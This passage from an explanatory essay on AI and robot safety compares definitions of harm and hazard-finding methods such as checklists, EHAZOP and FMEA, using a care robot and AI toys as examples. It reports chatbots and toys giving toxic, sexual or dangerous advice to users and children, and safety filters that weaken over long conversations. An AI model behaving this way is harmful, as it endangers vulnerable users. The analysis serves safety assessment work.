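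Fearnley and colleagues use social media as a precedent. Research linked the platforms to depression, addiction, disordered eating and other problems, and legislators decided that rules written for static websites were inadequate. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 places a duty of care on platforms and defines harm as "physical or psychological". It also makes it an offence to send a message known to be false, intending to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm, unless the sender has a reasonable excuse. In 2024, Australia passed a ban on social media for children under 16. Fearnley and colleagues also count at least 50 US state bills enacted to protect children online.

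This precedent shows that legislators can treat psychological harm as a safety matter. It is less useful to engineers, who cannot estimate from an age limit or a duty of care how likely a robot is to make its user anxious. Fearnley and Habli (2025) acknowledge in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that current laws do not define psychological harm, which makes it hard to determine which risks cause it.

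Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm broadly, as emotional or mental suffering or distress, from passing frustration, sadness or anger to the onset or worsening of a mental illness. They set the threshold low because a stricter test, such as a medical diagnosis, would miss much of what users experience. A product that causes such harm is not necessarily unsafe, because assessors may accept a high risk of mild frustration. If the care robot mishears the woman once a day, it harms her by this definition but may still be safe.

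### A bow-tie diagram for toxic output

Fearnley and colleagues apply bow-tie analysis to toxic chatbot output to show that existing methods can handle psychological harm. In one of their examples, a user asked Google's Gemini how many US households are led by grandparents, and Gemini answered that the user was a burden on society and should die.

The analyst puts an undesired event in the centre of the diagram, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive controls sit between the causes and the event and make the event less likely. Reactive controls sit between the event and its consequences and limit the damage. The table follows one path through the example from left to right.

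| Cause | Preventive control | Undesired event | Reactive control | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers monitor the system too little | More adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad answers | The chatbot produces toxic output | A limit on how much each user can interact with it | Minor or major psychological harm |

More detailed diagrams add escalation factors, which are conditions that weaken a control. For example, a user might evade a limit on use by opening a second account. The diagram also helps expose weak controls. A limit on use may help someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every day, but it doesn't reduce the harm from a single cruel message like Gemini's.

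The analyst still needs to know how often the event happens, and published figures may not help. Fearnley and colleagues cite a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which chatbots promoted eating disorders in response to 23% of prompts. The prompts included phrases such as "thinspiration", so the figure applies to users who seek such content, and the rate in ordinary use could be far lower.

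In their account, psychological harm can come from overwork as well as from toxic output. Dora, an automated assistant used in the UK's National Health Service, holds clinical conversations with patients by phone. If it handles all the simple cases, clinicians see only the difficult ones and may burn out faster, which can lead to errors that injure patients.

A third source is manipulation, and their starkest example is Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI. She sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that his extensive conversations with one of the company's chatbots had isolated him and worsened his depression, which the company denied. Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother’s lawsuit over son’s suicide* (2026) describes the case as one of the first in the US against an AI company for allegedly failing to protect children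 from psychological harm. Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle it in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that they also agreed in principle to settle suits by other families, without disclosing the terms or admitting liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause.

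An assessor cannot treat the case as proof that the chatbot caused the death, because the settlement left that question open. The case is also weaker support for a wider definition of safety than it seems, since a death counts as harm under even the narrowest definition. An engineer concerned only with physical harm would still have to examine isolation and depression as steps towards the death. The Gemini message is a better test of whether a wider definition is needed, because it could make a user suffer without any physical injury.

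### When discrimination causes distress

Fearnley and colleagues accept that people probably suffer when a badly designed system denies them care, falsely accuses them of owing money or leads to their wrongful arrest. This makes it difficult to exclude discrimination from the harms a safety assessment covers.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Algorithms that discriminated by ethnicity and income played a central part. Many families fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or vehicles. Some parents divorced, and there were suicides. The harm was systemic, but it also severely distressed identifiable people. An assessor who counts that distress has to examine its causes, which here include discrimination.

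Fearnley and colleagues could reply that safety covers the distress discrimination causes, while ethics covers the injustice. That division of outcomes is coherent, but the safety assessment would still have to include discrimination as a cause. Habli, who co-wrote their paper, says something similar in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025). *On the Meaning of AI Safety* keeps physical and psychological harm at the core and would integrate concerns such as discrimination and privacy violations "where causally relevant".

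This still leaves out unfairness that causes no distress. The stroke survivor whom the robot misunderstands six times a day is probably frustrated, and that frustration counts as harm. But if he has grown so used to being misunderstood that he no longer minds, the assessor has no distress to record, even though he still gets worse help than other users.

The argument from method is also too sweeping, because some discrimination is easy to measure. Varshney and Alemzadeh treat fairness as a kind of safety factor. They divide the risk of harm for a protected group by the risk for everyone else and require the result to stay below a limit such as 5/4, which they derive from the "four-fifths rule" used in studies of discrimination. In the earlier example, the robot misunderstood 15% of requests from stroke survivors and 3% from most other users. If we count each misunderstanding as an equal harm,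 the ratio is 5, four times the limit, and the manufacturer could discover this from recorded speech before selling any robots. The argument of Fearnley and colleagues does hold for long-term social harms, because nobody could measure in advance whether such robots will make society less welcoming to disabled people over 20 years.

In their later paper, Fearnley and Habli no longer take a side. They describe both extensions of safety as "concept creep", a psychologist's term for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. Their account of traditional safety already includes severe psychological injury such as trauma, so including milder mental harm mostly lowers the threshold of severity. Including systemic injustice adds a new type of problem. They think the widening may encourage developers to specify which harms they have considered. But it has also divided researchers, and if people confuse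 safety with other good properties, a company can present a more capable model as a safer one.

### Safety as one part of ethics

*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) argues that "safety is a subset of ethics". Avoiding harm is an ethical concern, so every safety concern is an ethical one, but ethics also includes other concerns. The paper argues that engineers make a conceptual mistake when they treat ethics as something to add once a system is safe, as they often do. It organises ethical concerns under four principles from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding unjustified harm, respecting human autonomy, and justice. Safety belongs to the second principle, along with privacy and psychological harms such as addiction. The paper's argument pattern, PRAISE, combines all four principles.

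Fearnley and colleagues hold much the same view but misleadingly suggest that safe AI systems are a subset of ethical AI systems. If that were true, every safe robot would be ethical. They also say that preventing physical and psychological harm is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be ethically acceptable, which implies the opposite, that every ethical robot is safe but some safe robots are unethical. The subset relation holds between safety concerns and ethical concerns, as Porter and colleagues describe it, and not between safe systems and ethical systems.

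The best reason to treat safety as part of ethics is that the size of a risk isn't enough to determine whether it is acceptable. Habli asks to whom it is acceptable and "given what else", and thinks that considering safety apart from fairness is counterproductive. Suppose two designs of the care robot would each cause ten falls a year in a thousand homes. The first spreads the falls evenly, so everyone's risk is about 1%. With the second, nine of the ten falls happen to the hundred heaviest users, whose risk is 9%, while everyone else's is about 0.1%. The heaviest users could reasonably object to the second design, even though it causes no more falls overall.

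Porter and colleagues also address unfairness that nobody feels. They point out that discrimination is wrong because it is unfair, and doesn't always cause harm. But they consider it "plausibly always a hazard", so they deal with biased systems under the principle of avoiding harm and return to fairness under justice. The stroke survivor's poor service would therefore go on the list whether or not he minded it. Assessors would have to avoid counting the same problem twice.

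But the subset claim does not settle which harms belong to safety. Someone who limits safety to physical harm can accept the claim and treat safety as a small subset of ethics. Fearnley and colleagues also warn that conflating safety with ethics may obscure which benchmarks measure safety and make it harder to weigh safety against other ethical goals. If the manufacturer reported only that the robot was "ethically acceptable", readers could not tell whether that verdict was based on good brakes or on large benefits to families. A joint assessment therefore needs a separate finding on physical risk, even if that finding is only part of the final decision.

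### Any loss that stakeholders will not accept

Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, starts a safety assessment with losses instead of types of injury. A loss is any outcome that stakeholders are unwilling to accept, such as a death, a failed mission or a leak of private information. Her method for finding the causes of losses is called STPA.

Leveson also uses "hazard" in a different sense from ISO/IEC. In her definition, which Dobbe quotes, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. For ISO/IEC, the hazard when the robot lifts the woman is the weight of her body above a hard floor, which is present in every lift. For Leveson, it would be something like "the robot is holding her without a secure grip", a state that designers can try to rule out. Leveson's definition also covers the technician's viewing, where the hazard could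 be "somebody can view the bedroom camera without the woman's permission".

Dobbe interprets seven of Leveson's lessons for AI, and several of them weaken the claim that safety methods cannot address systemic harms. One lesson is that reliable components do not guarantee a safe system. A crime-prediction model may pass a fairness test, but if police use it in a biased way, they will still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol too heavily, and those arrests become training data for the next model. Another lesson is that chains of events explain accidents poorly, so analysts should set constraints on the whole system, including its people and institutions. Leveson also doubts that probability is always the best way to express risk. Dobbe takes this to mean that designers should expect the model to fail and decide in advance how to prevent harm when it does.

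Dobbe uses the Dutch scandal to show what this would mean in practice. Any controller, whether a person or a machine, needs the power to act, a way to observe the situation, a model of the process it controls and a goal that includes safety constraints. The Dutch system used illegitimate inputs, took no account of what a false accusation does to a family and had no safeguards. A constraint such as "no family repays money before it has had a fair hearing" would have prevented much of the damage without anyone having to predict the future of discrimination in the Netherlands. Dobbe believes analysts would naturally have identified such hazards if they had included the human consequences in their model. That is plausible, but Dobbe analysed the system after the scandal, when the hazards were already known.

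The remaining lessons concern the people who build and run a system:

- Operators' errors are a product of the environment they work in.
- Software can be reliable and still unsafe, because serious accidents usually come from flawed requirements and not from coding errors.
- Systems tend to drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs.
- Blame gets in the way of safety because it discourages people from reporting problems.

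Suppose the care robot's manufacturer asks each remote supervisor to watch 40 homes. Switching every camera on and off takes too long, so the supervisors leave them all running. Disciplining a supervisor would not help, because the workload would stay the same. The manufacturer should assign each supervisor fewer homes or make the cameras switch off automatically.

An early definition of safety for machine learning is almost as broad as Leveson's notion of loss, because it does not require harm to be physical. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) defines safety as minimising the risk and epistemic uncertainty associated with harmful outcomes. Varshney and Alemzadeh develop this definition by counting an unwanted outcome as a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold. Risk is the expected cost, and epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that could in principle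 be removed.

An unfair loan decision can be a safety issue. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a model for approving loans for solar panels in rural India. Using applicants' surnames, which strongly indicate religion and caste, raised the model's accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made its decisions less fair. The harm a decision does also depends on whose interests are considered, because applicants want approval, the lender wants repayment and society wants equal treatment.

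Somebody who sees adverts only for badly paid jobs may end up with a worse life, but Varshney and Alemzadeh consider this too delayed and hypothetical to be a safety issue. Delay is a poor reason to exclude a harm, since it would also exclude cancer caused by asbestos. Assessors can treat a hypothetical harm as improbable or uncertain, and the definition already covers both. The threshold is more defensible. It excludes mild frustration from the assessment, whereas Fearnley and colleagues would record it and then probably accept it. Their approach takes more work, but it leaves a written decision that other people can challenge.

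Of the four positions, this one is the most open to the complaint that safety becomes a name for every value, because stakeholders can add any loss they like. In practice, the list for a single product is finite, and somebody has to write it before the analysis begins. Who writes it matters more. A manufacturer might include damage to its own reputation and forget the visiting nurse. Habli wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to take part in decisions about risk, and Dobbe wants vulnerable people to be included because safety methods always involve power. Even then, stakeholders may disagree. If the woman refuses the bedroom camera and her son-in-law will not accept a robot without it, the concept of an unacceptable loss does not determine whose refusal counts.

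### The care robot under each position

The table compares how the four positions treat five possible outcomes. The last column is based on the assumption that the woman and other users helped write the list of losses.

| Outcome | Physical harm only | Physical and psychological harm | Safety as part of ethics | Any unacceptable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She breaks a hip in a fall | Included | Included | Included as harm | Included |
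| She comes to dread being lifted | Only if the fear could lead to injury | Included | Included as harm | Included if listed |
| Stroke survivors get worse help | Only if a missed request could lead to injury | Their frustration is included, the inequality is not | Included as harm and as injustice | Included if listed |
| She can no longer manage her pills alone | Only if she could take the wrong dose | Probably included | Included as harm and as lost autonomy | Included if listed |
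| A technician secretly watches her undress | Left out | Left out unless she finds out | Included as an invasion of privacy | Included if listed |

The entry about her pills is uncertain because Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm as suffering or distress but give "cognitive atrophy" as an example, and a person can lose a skill without being distressed about it.

The list of unacceptable losses is the best starting point for a joint assessment because it can include the technician's viewing and does not require a forecast for every harm. The manufacturer can answer much of Albergotti's objection by labelling each entry as physical, psychological or a matter of rights, and assigning it to people with the right expertise. It can also reserve the word "safe" for claims about injury, because a family that reads "safe" on the box will probably think of falls and should not have to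 guess whether the word also covers the camera.

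## Finding ethical hazards with checklists and guide words

Once the manufacturer has listed the losses it will not accept, someone has to work out how the robot could cause them. One way is to go through a checklist of hazards that others have identified and decide which apply. Another is to use short prompts, called guide words, to imagine how each of the robot's functions could differ from what people expect. Researchers have tried both methods on ethical hazards, mostly with toys and home robots.

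### A checklist for a toy bear

In *RoboTed*, Winfield and Winkle (2020) used BS 8611 as the starting point for assessing an imaginary smart teddy bear. The bear, also called RoboTed, recognises its owner's face, responds to hugs, tells stories, sings, and crawls on motorised limbs. Its eyes are cameras, and its speech recognition and chatbot need an internet connection. It also has a child minder mode, which lets parents watch, listen and speak through the bear remotely. Winfield and colleagues later published a longer version that adds a real toy, Purrble.

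The assessment lists 13 hazards: two physical, five psychological, three to do with privacy and security, and three environmental. For each hazard, Winfield and Winkle describe the risk, rate it high, medium or low, and propose a way to reduce it. The table combines nine of their entries.

| Hazard | Risk | Level | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripping | Somebody trips over the bear as it crawls | Medium | The bear makes a crawling sound |
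| Addiction | The child plays obsessively and neglects her family | Medium | A function that makes the bear "sleep" |
| Deception | The child believes the bear has feelings for her | Medium | A chatbot that avoids language suggesting feelings |
| Over-trust by the child | She cannot tell whether her parents are listening | High | A signal when child minder mode is on, and the parents' own voices |
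| Over-trust by the parents | They come to rely on child minder mode | High | Remove the mode |
| Weak security | Hackers gain access to the sensors and controls | High | Strong encryption and password protection |
| Loss of privacy | Thieves obtain images and recordings of the child | Medium | Immediate deletion, with a way to audit it |
| Lack of transparency | Without records, nobody can investigate an accident | High | A secure data logger inside the bear |
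| Unrepairability | The bear's life ends early because nobody can fix it | Medium | Replaceable parts, especially the battery |

The assessment is most useful on over-trust. A child who doesn't know when her parents are listening might confide something she wants to keep from them. She might also tell the bear something she is too embarrassed to say to them directly, believing they are listening when they are not. Signals and different voices would reduce this risk, but removing the child minder mode eliminates it. Winfield and Winkle also recommend removing the mode, but their reason is that parents could come to depend on it. Their recommendation applies inherently safe design to a psychological hazard, though the manufacturer would lose a feature that parents might pay for.

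Some of the proposed changes conflict. Immediate deletion of a child's data protects her privacy, but if the bear harms her, an investigator needs records to find out how. As a compromise, Winfield and Winkle propose a logger that stores only the last few hours of data and never sends them to the cloud. This would help investigate a physical accident, such as somebody tripping over the bear. They also intend it for investigating psychological harm, but an obsession may develop over weeks, and by then the logger would have overwritten most of the evidence.

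Winfield and Winkle added several hazards that BS 8611 lacks, including weak security, missing data logs, and the uncanny valley, which is the fear or unease that an almost lifelike robot can cause. A checklist can therefore be a starting point for finding other hazards, but only if the assessors think beyond it. Winfield and Winkle describe the process as subjective and do not expect it to expose every ethical risk.

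### What testers found in real toys

RoboTed's assessors had no product to test. Five years later, real AI toys were on sale, and Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. One could not stay online long enough to be tested. The others were a teddy bear called Kumma, a stuffed rocket called Grok (unrelated to the AI model of that name) and a small wheeled robot called Miko 3.

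Several of the predicted hazards were present. When a researcher asked Miko 3 how it would feel if they left, it replied that it "would feel very sad". RoboTed's rule against language that suggests feelings would have prevented this answer, but the rule can also create problems. Spichak (2026) describes a five-year-old who told a toy "I love you", and the toy replied with a reminder to follow the guidelines. That reply suggests no feelings, but it could still hurt or confuse a child.

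Miko 3 also had features that could encourage obsessive play. It gave children "gems" for every day they used it, and when a researcher said they wanted to play with friends, it started a nursery-rhyme video. Its app offered paying customers a time limit, much like RoboTed's sleep function. Murray and colleagues set the limit to 30 minutes a day, but the robot kept going because the limit applied only to part of the phone app. In a week when they used the robot for over an hour, the app reported 19 minutes. A safety assessor who only checked that a time limit was provided would have recorded a protective measure that did not limit use of the robot.

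These tests show that the toys had hazardous features, but adults carried them out, so they provide no evidence that children became addicted. Children may also react differently. UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) describes a session in which eight children played with AI toys at the University of Washington. The children were curious at first, but the toys also provoked frustration and dislike.

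RoboTed's table treated privacy too narrowly because it covered only theft. The Grok rocket intruded on privacy without any theft. It listened whenever it was on, and several times it unexpectedly joined a conversation between researchers nearby. PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, and Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that one of them, a robotic pet made by Ropet, unexpectedly took photographs of a researcher, even in a mode that the company says stops it from taking new ones.

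The most serious omission from RoboTed's tables is what the chatbot might tell a child. Kumma told researchers where to find knives, pills and matches. When they switched it to a different language model, it explained step by step how to light a match. In conversations of up to an hour, it discussed sexually explicit topics and introduced some of them itself. Apart from the rule about feelings, none of the 13 entries covers what RoboTed says, although bad advice about matches could cause a house fire.

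This gap is easier to see now than it was in 2020. Murray and colleagues point out that Hello Barbie, a talking doll from 2015, chose its replies from thousands of prewritten lines, so its makers could read everything it might say. The makers of a modern chatbot can't do that. Even in 2020, though, RoboTed's designers wanted children to interrupt its stories with questions, so an assessor could have considered what would happen if a child asked a dangerous one.

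The tables also left out commercial pressure. Miko 3 sometimes suggested activities that only subscribers could open, and according to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), some toys limit free use to 30 hours a month. Parents have a strong reason to pay when their child is attached to such a toy. BS 8611 has a group of commercial and financial hazards, but Winfield and Winkle replaced its four groups with their own and did not include a commercial one. Assessors who reorganise a checklist should check that they have not omitted any of its hazards.

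Researchers at Common Sense Media judged 27% of the outputs from three AI toys inappropriate for children, while only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported an inappropriate remark. Common Sense Media concludes that the true rate is much higher than parents report, but the first figure is a share of outputs, many of them answers to deliberately difficult questions, and the second is a share of parents. If ordinary play produced inappropriate remarks 27% of the time, almost every family would get one on the first day. Parents may well miss some, since a third of them were unsure whether the toy had ever said anything inappropriate, but the comparison doesn't show how many.

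Kumma's maker, FoloToy, suspended sales after PIRG's findings, and The National (2025) reports that it changed the toy after an internal safety audit. In the 2026 tests, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, but two of the other toys gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects. PIRG had found the same problem the year before in one of them, a plastic bunny sold for children as young as three, and its maker had promised a detailed review.

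The safety filters in both toys that failed in 2026 became less reliable as conversations went on. An assessor can write "the chatbot gives dangerous advice" in a table without using the toy, but has to talk to it at length to find out that the filter weakens.

### How a guide word works

A checklist reflects what its authors already know, so it is least helpful with a new kind of product. HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, starts from the product's functions. Chemical engineers developed it to find out how a plant could depart from its design. A session goes roughly as follows:

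1. The group chooses a function and agrees on what it should do.
2. They combine it with a guide word, such as MORE, LESS, LATE or NONE, to describe a deviation.
3. They discuss what could cause the deviation and what harm could follow.
4. They note any existing protection, record the hazard and decide who will deal with it.

The group then repeats steps 2 to 4 with the next guide word. For example, the care robot's grip should be firm enough to hold the woman without hurting her. With MORE, the group considers a grip that cracks a rib; with LESS, one that lets her slip; and with LATE, arms that close after the lift has begun. The group skips combinations that make no sense. The guide words contain no information about robots, but going through them keeps the group from discussing only the failures that come to mind first.

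Menon and colleagues adapted this procedure to ethical hazards as EHAZOP. In ordinary HAZOP, a deviation is a departure from what the designers intended, whereas in EHAZOP it is a difference between what the user expects and what the robot does. This definition suits ethical hazards because a robot can deviate even when it works exactly as designed.

### Seven hazards from one word

Menon and colleagues tried EHAZOP on Ari, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen, at the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House. The five participants were the paper's own authors, three of them in the house and two online. Their expertise included architecture, narrative analysis, ethics and assistive robotics. They gave Ari three functions:

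- It reminds the user to take medication at a set time.
- It offers to set up a video call with a relative when the user seems lonely.
- It suggests stretching exercises when the user has not moved for a while, and gives feedback on them.

Their guide words were MORE, LESS, EARLY, LATE, OPPOSITE, IN ADDITION and NEVER. They could also combine a guide word with a feature of the robot, such as its size or autonomy. For example, they could consider what would happen if Ari arranged calls with more autonomy than the user expected. Menon and colleagues sometimes call AUTONOMY a guide word too, but it is a feature that the other guide words modify, and the project's website, Stories and Computing, lists it that way.

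Applied to the video calls, MORE produced seven hazards. The last column gives the view of most participants.

| Hazard | Scenario | Likely to be missed without EHAZOP? |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of privacy | The user objects to any monitoring of her face | No |
| Lack of informed consent | She never understood that Ari monitors her, or has forgotten | No |
| Loss of autonomy | She loses the skill or initiative to arrange calls herself | No |
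| Loss of control | Repeated offers break her concentration on a difficult task | No |
| Robot addiction | She takes the offers for friendship and comes to prefer Ari to people | Yes |
| Dehumanisation | She starts to see her own facial expressions as a problem | Yes |
| Erosion of confidence | Ari misreads her mood, and she doubts her own feelings | Yes |

The last column is weaker evidence than it seems. BS 8611 already includes addiction and dehumanisation, and addiction had its own entry in the RoboTed assessment, so a checklist would have prompted both. The discussion did add an account of how addiction might develop, which is more useful to a designer than the word "addiction" alone. For example, if users mistake Ari's offers for friendship, the designer could make the offers less frequent or less sympathetic in tone.

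BS 8611 does not include erosion of confidence or lack of associative control, a hazard the group found using the guide word OPPOSITE. Ari offers company as a remedy for feeling bad, so the user, who used to think of socialising as a pleasure, may come to associate it with something being wrong.

Some of the results also matter for physical safety. By combining MORE with AUTONOMY, the group imagined that Ari had learned when the user wanted to be monitored and stopped watching at other times, while she believed it was still watching. Menon and colleagues classify this as deception. In the care robot, the same deception could leave the woman on the floor after a fall, with nobody called to help. The group also noted that Ari's humanlike arms might lead users to expect more lifting capacity than it has. A user who leaned on one could be hurt.

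The workshop recorded 21 entries for two functions and Ari's physical design, covering about a dozen different hazards. The guide word MORE produced 15 of the entries. The group ran out of time and published no entries for the medication reminder or under EARLY, LATE, NEVER or IN ADDITION. A full study would take much longer. For a care robot with 20 functions, seven guide words would give 140 combinations, which would take more than 23 hours at ten minutes each, not counting time spent on the robot's size or autonomy.

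### The evening message

The procedure is easier to judge on a function that nobody has analysed before. Suppose the care robot messages the woman's son-in-law at eight every evening to report what she ate and whether she took her medicine, and that she has agreed to this. The table applies all seven guide words, and then MORE with AUTONOMY.

| Guide word | What differs from her expectation | Possible harm |
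|---|---|---|
| MORE | The message also lists her visitors and her trips to the toilet | She loses privacy and may stop inviting people |
| LESS | The message leaves out a missed dose | He assumes she took it, and she falls ill |
| EARLY | The robot reports a missed dose within minutes | She loses the chance to correct it herself or explain |
| LATE | The message arrives the next morning | Nobody notices a missed evening dose in time |
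| NEVER | The messages stop when he changes his phone number | She believes he is keeping an eye on her, but nobody is |
| IN ADDITION | The company sells the summaries to an insurer | Her premium rises |
| OPPOSITE | A service meant to keep them in touch leads him to stop phoning | She becomes lonelier |
| MORE + AUTONOMY | The robot decides to copy in her doctor | Her doctor learns things she had not chosen to share |

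The deviations under LESS, LATE and NEVER could all cause physical injury, while the others mainly threaten her privacy, her independence or her relationship with her family. A team can therefore find both physical and ethical hazards in one session, which is cheaper than holding two workshops and reveals conflicts early. For example, reporting a missed dose immediately would reduce the danger under LATE but create the problem under EARLY.

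The son-in-law uses the system too, so the group should repeat the exercise with his expectations. If he expects an alarm as soon as she misses a dose, the eight o'clock message counts as LATE even when it arrives on schedule.

Defining a deviation as a departure from what the user expects also misses some hazards. None of these guide words prompts the group to ask whether the son-in-law should receive a daily report at all, because the woman expects him to. They also miss the poor speech recognition, because the stroke survivor has grown used to being misunderstood. The group can partly fix this by comparing each user's service with what other users get, rather than with what that user expects. LESS would then mean "less than other users get", and the stroke survivor's problem would show up.

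### Creativity and the hazards that are hard to see

A group that looks at one user's expectations will also struggle to identify harms to whole societies. In *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, Menon and Rainer (2025) write that researchers and standards bodies have discussed unfairness and lack of transparency at length. They consider other ethical hazards harder to identify, such as systemic racial discrimination, automation bias (trusting a machine's output over better evidence) and cultural flattening.

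They do not define cultural flattening, but it usually means that cultures become more alike as everybody uses the same products. If robots in a million homes all encouraged their users to eat, exercise and socialise in the same way, each user might still find her own robot normal. The Ari workshop came closest to this hazard when participants noted that many cultures value stillness, so prompts to stretch might be disrespectful. Offending one user is a different effect from slowly changing what people across a million homes consider a good day, and it may need a different remedy.

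Menon and Rainer recommend using creativity to find ethical hazards. They argue that engineers have proven methods for finding safety hazards, but that the search for ethical hazards is usually ad hoc and depends on how good the team is. They also say that the law does not require anyone to show that ethical hazards are under control. They propose a family of methods called X-HAZOP, which includes EHAZOP and uses guide words mainly to start a conversation. In the Ari workshop, participants found the guide words less useful than the discussion that followed, so Menon and Rainer suggest that the facilitator gradually stop leading and just take notes.

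Two workshops at an arts centre in Belfast tested whether guide words help creativity in fiction. The 11 participants applied a version of the guide-word method called CHAZOP to one another's stories, spending about an hour on each. For instance, applying the guide word EARLY to the plot might lead someone to suggest revealing a character's motives sooner. Nine or ten of the participants (82% to 90%) felt that the method was creatively beneficial.

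This is weak evidence for using guide words on robots. The participants rated their own experience, no comparison group discussed stories without guide words, and improving a story is different from finding a hazard that everyone else had missed. It is also unclear why Menon and Rainer describe the benefit to professional writers as moderate when they give a mean score of 0.5, which would be close to the bottom of their scale of 0 to 5.

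Menon and Rainer describe X-HAZOP as reproducible, but its guide words keep changing. The 2024 paper has seven, the 2025 paper has eight, and the project's website has ten. Two teams might find different hazards just because they used different lists. In the 2025 list, the definition of REVERSE still refers to "the writer's assumed intent", apparently left over from the fiction version. Menon and Rainer also ran an EHAZOP workshop with school students. Its results would be the first evidence from people who did not invent the method, but they had not finished analysing them when the paper appeared.

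### Who is in the room

Nobody has a complete list of a robot's ethical hazards, so a workshop can show that a method finds some hazards, but not what share of all the hazards it finds. The tests of real toys partly check the RoboTed assessment, but this check was possible only because companies had already sold the toys to families.

Researchers could get a rough estimate of the number of missed hazards earlier by borrowing a method that biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose two teams analyse the care robot separately. One finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If it has also found half of all the hazards, there are about 30 in total (20 × 15 / 10). Together the teams have found 25, so they have missed about five. The estimate will be too low if the teams are made up of similar people, because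 they will tend to overlook the same hazards.

The published studies all have this weakness. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that bias may have affected the Ari workshop because the participants were also the study's authors. The same five people judged how useful their own method was, and no independent user, relative or carer took part. For their longer study, Winfield and colleagues assembled researchers interested in smart toys and responsible robotics, some of whom were working on Purrble. Those researchers knew the toy well but also had a reason to think well of it.

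Winfield and Winkle advise design teams not to rely on their own judgement, because hazards such as over-trust have no agreed measures and people from different cultures may react differently. They recommend involving potential users of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds, with psychologists or social scientists to help frame the questions and interpret the answers. They also want assessors to repeat the exercise as the product develops, so that users can respond to a working prototype.

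For the care robot, the group should include older people who need help with lifting, their relatives and visiting nurses. An engineer may worry most about the bedroom camera, while a woman who lives with the robot may care more that it reminds her about her pills in front of guests. The group also needs people who have had a stroke. A fast spoken discussion would disadvantage them just as the robot's speech model does, so the organisers should give them more time or let them contribute in writing.

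## Finding ethical hazards with FMEA and STPA

In a HAZOP session, a group takes one function at a time and imagines how it could depart from what people expect. But many ethical hazards arise from how an organisation uses a system that works as its makers intended. Safety engineers have two other methods. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they break a system into parts and list how each part can fail. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start with the losses they want to prevent and look for decisions that could cause them.

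Avola, a tool that caseworkers in a Dutch city use to decide whether people qualify for benefits, illustrates what FMEA and STPA can each find. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues studied it in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026). Avola recommends a decision by applying a coded version of welfare law, which legal experts have checked, to each applicant's records. It does not learn from data. The caseworker makes the final decision.

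### FMEA, part by part

FMEA goes back to a US military procedure of 1949, according to *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe seven steps:

1. List the parts of the product or the steps of the process.
2. List the failure modes of each one, meaning the ways it can go wrong.
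3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and score how likely the failure is to occur.
5. List the existing controls and score how likely they are to detect the failure.
6. Multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number.
7. Recommend actions, starting with the failures that have the highest numbers.

Rismani and colleagues give a detection score of 10 to the failures that people are most likely to detect, but this would give a fault everybody notices a higher priority than an otherwise identical one nobody notices. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) instead gives higher scores to failures that are harder to detect. In its example of an AI tool that looks for lesions on scans, one hard-to-spot failure scores 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10 for detection, which multiply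 to 240. With the detection scale reversed, the same failure would score only 24.

The table applies FMEA to three steps of a benefits decision, with invented scores and 10 for the failures that are hardest to detect.

| Step | Failure mode and cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch records | An income record is out of date because an employer reported late | An eligible applicant gets no benefit | 8 | 6 | 8 | 384 |
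| Apply the rules | A rule excludes self-employed people because its authors misread the law | Eligible self-employed applicants get no benefit | 8 | 2 | 7 | 112 |
| Send the decision | The letter goes to an old address | The applicant misses the deadline to object | 6 | 3 | 5 | 90 |

The faulty data step comes first. In the Dutch study, an ombudsman's researcher raised the same possibility, that a check against government records could fail because the data were old. The city could show applicants the record and ask them to confirm it before refusing a claim. If that lowered the detection score from 8 to 2, the priority number would fall to 96. The number is only a rough guide because the scores are ranks, not measurements.

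The second row shows a problem with using FMEA for fairness. Suppose one applicant in a thousand is self-employed. An assessor who looks at all applications will give the faulty rule a low occurrence score, even though it fails for every self-employed applicant. Khlaaf traces this kind of difficulty to FMEA's origins in hardware. Hardware parts fail at random, but a misread law causes the same error every time. The assessor can partly correct the misleading score by scoring occurrence separately for each group of applicants.

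A thorough assessor would also list the caseworker's review as a step. The obvious failure mode is that the caseworker accepts a wrong recommendation, with inattention as the cause and training as the remedy. But the seven steps don't prompt the assessor to find out how many minutes the caseworker has for each file.

### STPA, from losses to causes

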